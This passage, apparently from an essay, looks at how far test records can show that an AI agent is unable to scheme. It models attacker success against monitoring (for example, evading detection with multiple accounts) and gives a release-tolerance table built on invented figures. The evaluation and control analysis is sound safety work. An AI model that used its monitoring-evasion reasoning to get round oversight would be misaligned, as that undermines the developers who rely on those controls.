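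A perfect test record would not have met RobotCorp's target either. Suppose, to add an invented number, that the agent writes 10,000 pieces of code in the three months. The chance of harm from scheming would have to be below 1 in 400 million for each piece, which would take 1.2 billion clean test runs to show. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* puts the usual standard for systems that can cause severe harm at around one in a billion, and adds that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system's behaviour alone. (RobotCorp's own target is not beyond criticism. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of any derivation for the figure of 1 in 10,000 among the open objections.)

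### The case against zero tolerance

One exception doesn't necessarily justify stopping a release. Blocking a system after any recorded success would cause many false alarms, because even a good grader will eventually pass a failed run. Developers could also improve their chances of release by testing less. These problems are good reasons to investigate an exception before acting on it, but not to discount one that evaluators have confirmed.

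Jones and colleagues similarly point out that deliberate searches for bad behaviour can find cases too rare ever to occur in practice. That is a fair criticism for ordinary users, but it is less convincing when attackers run the same kind of search.

Other safeguards can make an exception tolerable by limiting the attempts. Suppose each attempt either succeeds, with probability p, or gets the attacker caught and blocked, with probability d, or does neither. An attacker who carries on until one of the first two happens succeeds with probability

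p / (p + d)

With p at 0.33% and d at 5%, the attacker's chance of success is about 6%, however many attempts they are willing to make. Without monitoring, the chance over 1,000 attempts was 96%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts without being recognized has a 48% chance. If the developer publishes the model's weights, so that people can run it on their own machines, d is zero. A developer who relies on monitoring has moved from an inability argument to a control argument and has to test the monitoring, including against the password route.

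The decision also depends on how severe a successful attack would be. At 0.33%, 1,000 attempts produce about three break-ins on average. If each costs $10,000 to repair, the expected damage is about $33,000, which a useful product may justify. If a single success could kill many people, neither the low average nor the size of the benefit is very reassuring. Withholding K may also achieve little if attackers can already use one of the nine systems that get in 22% of the time. That argument holds only if attackers have access to those systems, and it weakens if the developers restrict them.

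So zero tolerance is the right standard for the claim and often the wrong one for the product.

### Tolerance by purpose

The table gives what I consider reasonable in common situations, with figures from the invented example. k is the number of attempts, and R is the highest acceptable chance that at least one succeeds.

| Purpose | Exceptions | Attempts | Severity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
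| Explain past intrusions | 1 in 198 successes | Already over | Any | Say "almost always" and describe the exception |
| Forecast accidents in ordinary use | 0.33% of runs | Expected volume of use, with nobody searching for failures | Limited | Plan for about three per 1,000 uses and check the rate after release |
| Release with access that the developer can monitor and cut off | 0.33% of runs, upper bound 1.6% | Few, if the monitoring works | Limited and repairable | Release can be reasonable; calculate the risk from the upper bound |
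| Release the weights | One confirmed route | Unlimited | Limited and repairable | Assume that attackers will find and share the route, and release only if that would be acceptable |
| Release in any form | One confirmed route | Many | Severe | Drop the inability argument; release only if other safeguards stop this route under attack |
| Release in any form | One unresolved exception | Many | Severe | Treat it as real until someone explains it |
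| Release in any form | None in n runs | Many | Severe | Do not rely on the record alone unless n is at least about 3k/R and the tests resemble real attacks |
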